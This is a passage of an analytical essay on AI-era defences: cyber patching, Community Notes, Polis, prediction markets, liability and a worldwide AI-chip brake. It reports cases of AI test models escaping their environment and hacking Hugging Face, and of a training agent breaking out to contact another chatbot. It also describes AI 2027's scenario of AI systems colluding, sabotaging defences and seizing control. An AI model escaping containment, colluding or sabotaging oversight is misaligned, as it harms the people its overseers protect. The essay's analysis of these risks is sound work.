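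The shortage of people who can fix flaws is the bigger problem. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Mozilla had earlier asked it to speed up. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, many of them unchecked, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single Firefox release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching eventually favours defenders, but they assumed that defenders fix every flaw they find. That is much more realistic for Firefox than for a project that volunteers maintain in their spare time.

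### What attackers have been doing

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

The attackers used automated tools, some free to download, that companies normally use to test their own defences. The tools look for systems that anyone on the internet can reach, then quickly try long lists of weak passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that these attackers exploited neither new memory bugs nor known flaws that their victims had failed to patch. So a company could have installed every repair from Project Glasswing and still have been just as exposed to these attacks.

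This pattern differs somewhat from the NCSC's forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Attackers apparently have enough other ways into systems that they seldom need to exploit software flaws. This may also explain why VulnCheck found attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The other 440 weren't necessarily harmless, since defenders are supposed to fix flaws before anyone uses them.

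Preventable attacks can still do great damage when there are many more of them. Suppose 2% of organisations have a password that an automated tool can guess. A criminal who has time to try 1,000 organisations gets into 20. If AI lets the criminal try 50,000, they get into 1,000. Halving the share of organisations with weak passwords would still leave 500 break-ins. Basic security therefore has to improve a great deal just to keep losses where they were.

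Some attackers pair the tools with cheap open-weight models, and others buy model access from illegal resellers, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported. Resale weakens the vetting that trusted access depends on.

It is too early to say how much harm the rise has caused. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites NCSC figures of 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, for the year to August 2026. That year ended just before the rise began, so the figures can serve as a baseline but don't cover the recent attacks.

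Defenders can also cause damage by rushing. In December, TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggested that rushed updates, rather than hackers, had caused many of the previous month's failures in banking, air traffic control and other systems. Earlier, in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations have good reason to test a fix on a few machines first, but the delay gives attackers more time.

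### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, AI models OpenAI was testing inadvertently hacked another company, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window*, which called on organisations to use AI to repair their systems before attackers had equally good models. He said open-weight models were only a few months behind the best ones in hacking ability.

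Brockman tried this on his personal website. An OpenAI model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, including outdated code and settings that let others forge emails from him. It then fixed them in about an hour. He admits that attackers probably couldn't have used many of them individually. But several were ordinary bad settings, much like the weaknesses in the NCSC's recent cases, so AI models could plausibly help with common mistakes as well as obscure bugs.

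His site was also very easy to repair, because it has one owner and a few static pages, and nobody would be harmed if it went down for an afternoon. A water company, by contrast, may depend on a 20-year-old control system that it can't switch off and whose supplier no longer exists.

Whether the window is long enough therefore depends on the defender. Changing a weak password takes minutes, so a few months is plenty of time, although attackers are already trying those passwords. A hospital that needs two years to replace an old system can't finish before open models catch up, but it can disconnect the system from the internet or isolate it from the rest of the network. The idea of a window is most useful for cases in between, such as flaws that only the best models can find and that a supplier can repair within weeks.

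*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on 27 August. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency, governments to pay for the protection of essential services, and AI companies to provide models, money and practical help. It sets no deadlines and commits nobody to a particular sum. Its most useful proposal is that security companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work.

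A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. These are sensible choices because such defenders most often lack money.

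The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out. It therefore costs OpenAI less than $1 billion in cash, and it may win customers who start paying when the credit runs out. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI announced the programme on the same day that it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its own "Critical" category for cyber capability. OpenAI sells both the models and the protection, so it also gains when customers believe they must act at once. None of this makes the warning false, and the NCSC's report suggests that the predicted attacks did arrive that autumn.

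The form the money takes matters more than OpenAI's reasons for giving it. Project Glasswing's figures suggest that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and credit for an AI model doesn't pay a volunteer to spend a week on repairs. The model would help if it wrote and tested patches that maintainers could approve quickly, which OpenAI says is its goal. Small water companies often have nobody who could act on a list of weaknesses, so training and hands-on help may do more for them than access to the model. Even if the whole billion dollars were divided among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get only $20,000.

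### Are defenders gaining?

Companies with paid security staff and automatic updates are probably gaining ground, and Firefox is the best example. Volunteer maintainers are patching more flaws than in May but falling further behind the reports. Organisations with weak passwords and exposed systems have been losing ground since September. The evidence shows that AI has made defenders much better at finding flaws, but it does not yet show that AI has made people safer.

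A better measure than the number of flaws discovered would follow each serious flaw until nearly everyone had installed the repair, and record how many systems remained exposed and for how long. Suppose 1,000 websites have a flaw that attackers could find. The developers take 30 days to repair it, half the sites install the repair at once, and the other half take another 80 days. The total exposure is 70,000 site-days, with 30,000 before the repair is ready and 40,000 after.

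| Change | Exposure in site-days |
|---|---|
| None | 70,000 |
| The developers repair the flaw in 3 days instead of 30 | 43,000 |
| They also persuade the slow half to install it in 40 days | 23,000 |

In the second row, more than 90% of the remaining exposure comes from slow installation, which neither Anthropic's patch count nor VulnCheck's would show.

Researchers could also estimate how many flaws are left in a program by having two teams search it separately. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 are the same. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found about 40% of all the flaws, the program has around 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 are left. The teams should use different methods, because two similar AI models would tend to miss the same flaws and make the program look safer than it is. If the estimated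 number of flaws left kept falling as better models arrived, defenders would be gaining.

The most important measure is how many organisations attackers break into. Governments could survey the same random sample of organisations every few months, so that a rise in reporting isn't mistaken for a rise in attacks. OpenAI could go further by using a lottery to decide which eligible applicants get help first, then comparing them with those still waiting. If 4% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in each year and the programme halved that, a year-long trial would need about 1,100 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations for its cyber models by September, so a trial of that size is realistic.

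## Judging information and making group decisions

Criminals who break into a hospital's computers are obviously the attackers, but in an argument about a vaccine or an election, each side may think the other is spreading falsehoods. If a government or company ruled on which claims are false, people who distrust it would ignore its rulings. Buterin therefore prefers tools that combine the judgements of many people who disagree.

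### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

Volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A simple vote would favour whichever side had more raters. An early version showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and researchers warned that organised groups could abuse it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter employees, describes the method that replaced it, which selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

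The method predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), with this formula:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The algorithm finds the values that best predict the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint scores. In the original version, X shows a note if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40 and rejects it at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

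In this invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and 20 have a score of −1. All are equally lenient, and the overall average is 0.3.

| | Helpful, group of 80 | Helpful, group of 20 | Simple vote | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 | Hidden |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Shown |

Note A wins the simple vote, but viewpoint explains most of its support. The formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. Viewpoint explains none of Note B's support, so all of its above-average rating counts as helpfulness.

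If only the larger group has rated a note, and all of them liked it, the ratings alone can't show whether the note is helpful or merely partisan. The method therefore penalises large values, and penalises the helpfulness term five times as heavily as the viewpoint scores. In this example, the note's ratings are 0.7 above average, and the method attributes about 0.58 of that to viewpoint and only 0.12 to helpfulness. The note stays hidden until people on the other side like it too.

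X has since added more checks, but no employee has to rule on each note. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results, but it still decides how much to publish. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings from a file that X released in June. Three weeks later, X's latest file contained only 56 million usable ratings, and the June file was no longer available.

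### Whether the notes work

Opponents can agree on a note that is false, but the notes seem to be accurate on at least one contentious subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues on X's Community Notes team, cites a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on Covid and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Notes about a battle that began an hour ago may be less reliable, because note writers have much less published research to cite than they do on vaccines.

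Notes also change what people believe. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts, with or without a note. People who saw notes that the method scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The evidence on sharing is less consistent. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But a note can't undo earlier sharing. If three-quarters of a post's reposts would have happened before the note appeared, a 46% cut in the rest would reduce the total by only about 12%.

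*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) points out that one research team reached two seemingly conflicting results. In one analysis, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but in another they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing may also explain this difference. Both results could be right if notes work well once they appear but usually appear too late, or on too few posts, to affect overall engagement.

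R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For notes that got a verdict, it typically took about six hours, and for a tenth of them it took nearly two days. This doesn't include the time before somebody wrote the note. Most notes never got a verdict, and X showed only 8.9% of the notes written by people. Many of the others were probably wrong or unnecessary, but some had too few ratings.

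Notes are also least likely to appear on the most divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 27% of the notes written about scams, but only about 7% of notes about elections or immigration and 6% of notes about Israel and Gaza. Community Notes therefore works best when the two sides already agree on who the attacker is, as they usually do with a scam.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about more than left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note a second viewpoint score, their predictions of held-back ratings improved by 6%, though a third score hardly helped. They interpret the second score as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and major newspapers, mainly because notes on Covid and Ukraine had the most extreme scores.

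They found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had shown 72% of those that divided people least on the second score, but only 12% of those that divided them most. Adding the second score wouldn't be enough to get more of these notes shown. Requiring agreement on both scores would probably mean X showed fewer notes, while requiring agreement on either would mean it showed more. Somebody has to decide which divides raters must agree across, so even this method depends on some central judgement.

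### Hiding a note is easier than forcing one through

In the invented example, 15 of the 20 people in the smaller group like Note B. If three of them changed their ratings to "not helpful", Note B's helpfulness would fall to 0.375 and X would hide it. Eight people in the smaller group would have to change their ratings for X to show the partisan Note A. The rule is fairly good at keeping one-sided notes out, but a small group can block a good one.

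The Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram users organising to get Community Notes hidden after X had started showing them. It is hard to know how often such campaigns succeed, because honest raters change their minds too. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated raters and notes. They found that the method for selecting notes suppressed a substantial share of helpful ones, and that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

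X's main protection is to ignore unreliable raters. The original version excluded anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than about two-thirds of the time. Together with a check on people's own notes, this removed roughly half of all raters. Excluding them makes crude sabotage harder, but it also shuts out honest people who often disagree with the majority. A patient saboteur could still avoid exclusion by rating ordinary notes sensibly and only a few important ones dishonestly.

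### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that write notes, but people still decide which ones appear by rating them. A new program must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks, such as whether the links work. Its daily limit then depends on its success rate, the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

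A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day. Its own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Some of them might have written a note if the AI had not been faster, so the 42% probably overstates how many extra posts the AI covered.

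AI notes appear to be good. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X still showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13%) than of the human notes (18%), probably because most of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings.

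The R Street Institute found that X showed 18% of all AI notes, twice the share for human notes. That comparison is less fair because the two groups wrote about different posts, and AI writers see only posts that users have already flagged in some way. People who rated an AI note unhelpful most often complained that the post didn't need one, and some of these notes corrected jokes.

Control over writing notes has become much more concentrated. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in early May. Those eight accounts may have fewer than eight independent owners, since the Community Writer uses several. Human raters can still reject its notes, but one company now has a great deal of influence over which posts get a correction and how it is worded.

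X also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful. Such a model could become good at writing notes that both sides approve because they share the same mistake. To limit X's advantage, the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, and anyone can copy its code. All these programs still need somebody to establish the facts. R Street Institute examined a set of AI notes and found that they often cited Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers.

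### How Polis finds agreement

On Polis, the discussion tool that Buterin mentions alongside Community Notes, people vote on short statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's, so they have little to gain from picking a fight. The software groups people who vote alike, then identifies statements that every group supports.

Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, with a small adjustment when few people have voted. If 95% of a group of 800 and 40% of a group of 200 agree with a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with scores 0.49, so Polis ranks it higher. Community Notes rewards the same kind of agreement but places people along a continuous scale instead of dividing them into groups.

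Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult people about Uber. Participants disagreed about the company but agreed on matters such as insurance and safety, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. This is a good example of how Polis can help, but ministers could have ignored the results, and the participants had chosen to take part. A statement that everyone accepts can also be too vague to settle anything. For example, both sides may want "fair competition" while disagreeing about whether Uber should exist.

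Polis is also vulnerable to people who vote under many names. In 2016, Ethereum's users avoided that problem with Carbonvote, which weighted each vote by how much of the currency the voter held. Opening more accounts didn't give anyone more votes, but a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Buterin would now combine several signs of membership, such as attending events or contributing to the software. Zero-knowledge proofs could let people show that they are unique members without giving their names.

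### How prediction markets turn bets into probabilities

A typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to make 10 cents by buying, while someone who thinks it is 50% likely expects to make 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until few people see a profit in trading further, so others can read a price of 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%. Small errors can remain because fees and the need to tie up money for months can make them unprofitable to correct.

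During the fight over Sam Altman's job in 2023, prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, helped Buterin judge how much each piece of news mattered. But market prices can be wrong. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. Prices pointed to the correct outcome in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The sites covered different questions, so these percentages don't rank them fairly. The price of the same contract also differed between sites, which suggests that traders were slow to correct mistakes.

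Buterin's main complaint is that few people trade on anything except the most famous events. A sponsor can help by funding a program that always accepts trades and raises its price as people buy. In a common design by Robin Hanson, a sponsor can keep a yes-or-no market open by risking at most $69. But anyone could move that market's price from 50% to 70% by spending about $51. If the true chance was 50%, the contracts they bought would be worth about $42 on average, so they would lose only about $9. With 100 times the subsidy, they would lose about $870.

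When someone manipulates a market's price, other traders can profit by correcting it, so they should undo the manipulation. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested this in 2025 by making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people use play money. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when people could compare the price with an outside forecast. Real money might give traders more reason to correct errors, but an obscure market may have nobody watching it.

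A prediction market also needs someone to decide what happened. In 2025, people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket over whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. Many news reports said he had worn one in June, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on such disputes, decided he hadn't. A market can therefore change who judges a factual dispute without settling it.

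### Which of these tools are defences

Buterin admits to shoehorning, which is a fair criticism mainly of Polis, since people trying to agree on taxi rules aren't defending against an attacker. Polis could even help an attacker, because its votes show which statements most divide opposed groups as well as what the groups share, and a propagandist could spread the divisive ones.

Community Notes defends readers against people who want to mislead them, and its designers expected some raters to be dishonest. It often fails to show a good note in time, but it does little to help people who post falsehoods. Scam warnings in digital wallets are an even clearer example of defensive technology. Buterin wants wallets to include them by default, so that people get a warning before they approve a payment to a thief.

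In *d/acc*, Buterin says prediction markets are useful in both cooperative and hostile settings. This is plausible for a busy market, where a liar has to risk money against better-informed people. A market with three traders gives much less protection, and a manipulated price may mislead people more than an ordinary rumour because it looks like an impartial forecast.

Funders should therefore judge these tools by different results. They should check whether Community Notes reduces the number of people who see and believe falsehoods, even while organised groups try to prevent this. For Polis, a better test is whether opponents reach decisions they still accept a few years later.

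## Superintelligent AI and the case for slowing it down

Waiting a few years to see which tools work makes sense only if superintelligence doesn't arrive first. The AI safety researchers whose criticism Buterin found most compelling thought it might come in about six years. They accepted that societies could concentrate on building defences if they had half a century to prepare, but thought that with only six years, societies would also have to slow down the dangerous work through strong regulations that might upset powerful people.

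Six years is a short time to develop and deploy the defences Buterin favours. Solar panels took decades to become cheap, and Balvi's open Covid vaccine is still entering trials years after the pandemic began. More money would speed up some of this work, but people would still have to fit filters in millions of buildings. In *d/acc*, Buterin therefore considered which restrictions he would support if AI was very dangerous and superintelligence might be five years away.

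### How much time there might be

Forecasts vary a lot, even among people who are worried. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, pointed out in 2025 that even forecasters with short timelines saw a fair chance of having decades left. Buterin wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty.

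Recent evidence favours the shorter estimates. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

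Governments can prepare for superintelligence before they know when it will arrive. If an emergency brake takes three years to build, they have to start while superintelligence still seems like it could be decades away.

### Making somebody pay for the damage

Buterin distrusts detailed AI rules because they go out of date. He had defended a California bill, SB 1047, against the charge that it threatened open-source AI. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained one of the best models for about $6 million, and for some other new models, costs were shifting from training to running them.

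His first answer is liability, which lets people sue for harm even if the law doesn't describe the technology that caused it. He considers four groups who could be held liable.

| Who pays | What it encourages | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Choosing AI that does what they ask | Many are anonymous or too poor to pay |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Checking how customers use a model | Nobody may be providing the service if people run an open model themselves |
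| Developers | Building safer models | They can't control or recall an open model after releasing it |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Securing computers and laboratories before an attack | Some can't afford to, and they may be victims too |

Buterin prefers user liability because people who are liable for an AI's actions will want one that keeps checking what they intend. He compares such systems to "mecha suits for the human mind". User liability also gives companies less reason to close their models or spy on customers. He admits that many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but says the average customer of an AI company has enough to lose to demand a safe product. Where user liability falls short, he would also hold deployers and developers liable, since they have more money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

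His most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. It is also the closest to d/acc, because it would give every organisation with a computer a reason to secure it. But a small water company that can't afford to replace its control system would face a lawsuit without being any safer. The rule would work better if it applied only to owners who had ignored affordable precautions.

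OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, shows how the four kinds of liability could overlap. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing without their usual safeguards used a software flaw to escape their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it would have been liable under three of the four rules. If the models had then used Hugging Face's computers to attack somebody else, Hugging Face could also have been liable under the fourth.

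Liability works much less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $5 billion on prevention, even though the world would gain from spending up to 100 times as much. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Courts also have little power over armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

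Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants liability as well as safety rules. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he argues that a company should pay for damage it carelessly causes even if it has followed every regulation. This is sensible for ordinary accidents, but something other than liability has to prevent damage too large for any company to pay for.

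### A brake on the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacency. The most advanced version of his plan has four steps:

1. Manufacturers fit a secure chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to laptops or phones.
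2. Every week, three international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The secure chip lets the hardware run for another week only if it receives all three signatures.
4. In an emergency, one or more of the bodies stop signing, and the hardware shuts down everywhere within a week.

The same signatures work on every machine, so the three bodies can't keep a favoured company or army running while everybody else stops. The scheme would do developers little harm before an emergency. Buterin also thinks the nuisance of going online for a signature every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

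Because all three signatures are required, any one body can easily start a pause, even by accident. If each body had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide shutdown each year would be about 14%. One body could also threaten to withhold its signature to get something it wanted. Requiring only two signatures would reduce both risks, but two bodies would then have to agree before a pause could begin.

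#### Tampering and old chips

A phone thief may have a few hours to break into a secure chip, but a government could put engineers to work on one for years. If they found a method that worked on a common design, they might be able to bypass the chips in thousands of machines. Anybody who stole all three signing keys could also keep their machines running through a pause. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would help with large data centres but could miss a hidden one.

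Most of the chips already in use would have no lock. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, every new chip had a lock, and the old ones kept running, locked chips would make up half the total after one year, 90% after more than three years, and 99% after nearly seven. If superintelligence is six years away, the stronger version of the brake would arrive too late unless governments also found and controlled the old chips.

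Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a way to slow the development of superintelligent AI. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to control AI chips together. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could track new chips at the source. They would look for existing chips using sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, which the planners estimate would find 98.5% of them. The two countries would then move the chips to data centres that each other's inspectors could visit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

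Plan A would let AI companies keep working under supervision, with a shared limit on how capable their models could become. That is much less disruptive than a shutdown, but inspectors would have to know what the machines were doing, which Buterin's lock doesn't require.

#### Getting rivals to agree

Both plans need America and China to cooperate. If only American chips had locks, Chinese companies could keep working through a pause, and American companies would fight it. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that America first gain a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this combines the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and wants limits that apply equally to everyone.

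Plan A's supporters expect China to agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, America has more to give up. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, though the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections may increase pressure for such restrictions.

An agreement to pause may not last, either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. Governments can't count on extending a pause, so they need to know what they want to finish during it.

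#### When laptops catch up

Buterin calls both liability and the hardware brake stopgaps. He expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, and he would exempt laptops from the brake.

That rate of progress would also shorten the delay a pause could achieve. Suppose the largest data centres have ten million times the computing power of a laptop. To close that gap in five years, hardware and software together would have to improve about 25-fold each year. At that speed, progress would cancel out a 90% cut in computing power in about nine months, and a 99% cut in about 17. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Even so, a delay of one or two years is realistic, and defenders would have to use that time well.

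### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

In July 2025, Buterin made a more optimistic argument about what defenders could do. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the writer Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that it wrongly believes is loyal. American and Chinese AI systems secretly cooperate, gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

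Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, republished Buterin's essay with his own comments. Buterin had accepted the AI 2027 scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, although he expected AI to take longer. He objected that the scenario gave the attacker future technology but left the defenders with roughly today's. He argued that a society able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as in the scenario, should also have much better protection against disease, perhaps including a wearable device that could make and inject a treatment as soon as its owner was infected. He added that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

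He thought a biological war against such an AI would be extremely dangerous, but probably wouldn't kill everyone quickly and cleanly as long as local authorities ran their own security without relying on the hostile AI and people had AI that was loyal to them.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that an aligned rival AI, one that behaved as its makers intended, could in principle defeat any particular attack. But he doubted such a rival would exist. He expected the leading company to absorb its competitors or drive them out of business, and thought an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose. Making an AI safe takes time, so the more careful companies could easily fall that far behind.

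#### Whether a six-month lead matters

Buterin discussed this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If everybody's AI improves at the same constant rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if the rate keeps rising, the leader pulls away. If AI capability doubles every year, a company with a six-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

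Tom Davidson, a researcher in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, thought six months might still be manageable, because an attacker would need years to build factories and robots. This holds for a slow takeover that depends on heavy industry, but not for a virus, which can spread while the defenders are still making filters. Davidson also saw Buterin's argument as a reason to have several AI projects instead of one, since one safe project among them might be enough to protect everybody. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, answered that if all the projects went wrong, the AI systems might cooperate against humans and divide the gains.

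#### The route nobody defended

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic objection. Buterin had found a defence against each of the scenario's methods of attack, such as disease, hacking and persuasion. Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people could plan for.

Even closing all the known routes would be hard. If there were ten, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of closing each, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one stayed open. An attacker needs only one, and this calculation leaves out routes nobody has thought of.

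OpenAI learned how easily this can happen after the Hugging Face accident. It cut many of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for jobs such as recording data and checking passwords. It then had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, an agent in training still got out and contacted another company's chatbot, even though it was far less capable than a superintelligence and OpenAI's engineers knew which danger they were trying to prevent.

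The case also supports Buterin in one way, because AI did most of the searching for weaknesses. But defenders can rely on that help only if the AI reports what it finds. Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the hostile systems would design most of the defences, and could make bad versions of any that threatened them. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences. If the AI kept missing good ideas on that list, its makers would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because experts disagree about priorities all the time, and a deceptive AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered.

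Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, questioned whether people would build defences in time even when they could. Some chatbot users had developed delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it.

Buterin's argument shows that a takeover need not be as easy as in *AI 2027*. The argument is strongest if several AI projects stay close in capability, at least one is trustworthy, and defences are already in place. A pause could help with all three, so his hardware brake and his reply to *AI 2027* mostly support each other.

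### Tools first, then merging

Even if all of this works and people survive the arrival of superintelligence, Buterin worries in *My techno-optimism* about what they would do next. He asked people to name a story about superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and most chose Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Humans in these books live long, comfortable lives, but Buterin sees them as pets of the Minds, the machines that make nearly all the important decisions.

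He doesn't think ordinary humans could stay in charge of superintelligent machines for long, either. He compares such a machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could probably talk the child into signing a paper that frees the adult. Competition would also push societies to let machines decide, because those that did would outperform those that didn't.

His alternative begins with AI as a tool that a person directs, instead of an agent that works on its own for long periods. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and eventually brain–computer interfaces would then make communication between person and machine much faster. The resulting superintelligence would be a close combination of the two.

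Timing is a problem. A brain implant needs surgery, long trials and regulatory approval, whereas a company can send new software to millions of computers in a day. If superintelligence is six years away, most people won't have an implant when it arrives.

The competition that makes Buterin doubt human control also threatens his alternative of merging humans with AI. Suppose a job takes an AI an hour, and a person needs another hour to direct and check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the pair needs 66 minutes, but the AI working alone needs only six. A brain link is supposed to shorten the human's hour, but it would have to keep shortening it as fast as AI improved. Eventually the human part might contribute so little that "merging" would only mean approving the AI's decisions.

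Attackers could also target a brain implant, and a hacked one might reveal or alter what its user thinks. Buterin notes that the leading brain–computer projects are proprietary, so their users would depend on one company for a device connected to their brain. He wants public funding for open versions. Because the plan is meant to preserve human freedom, it would also need to protect people who refuse an implant from being left behind.

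The first stage requires no brain surgery and is worth having even if the last never arrives, because a tool that stops and asks gives its user a chance to notice a mistake.

### What companies held back in 2026

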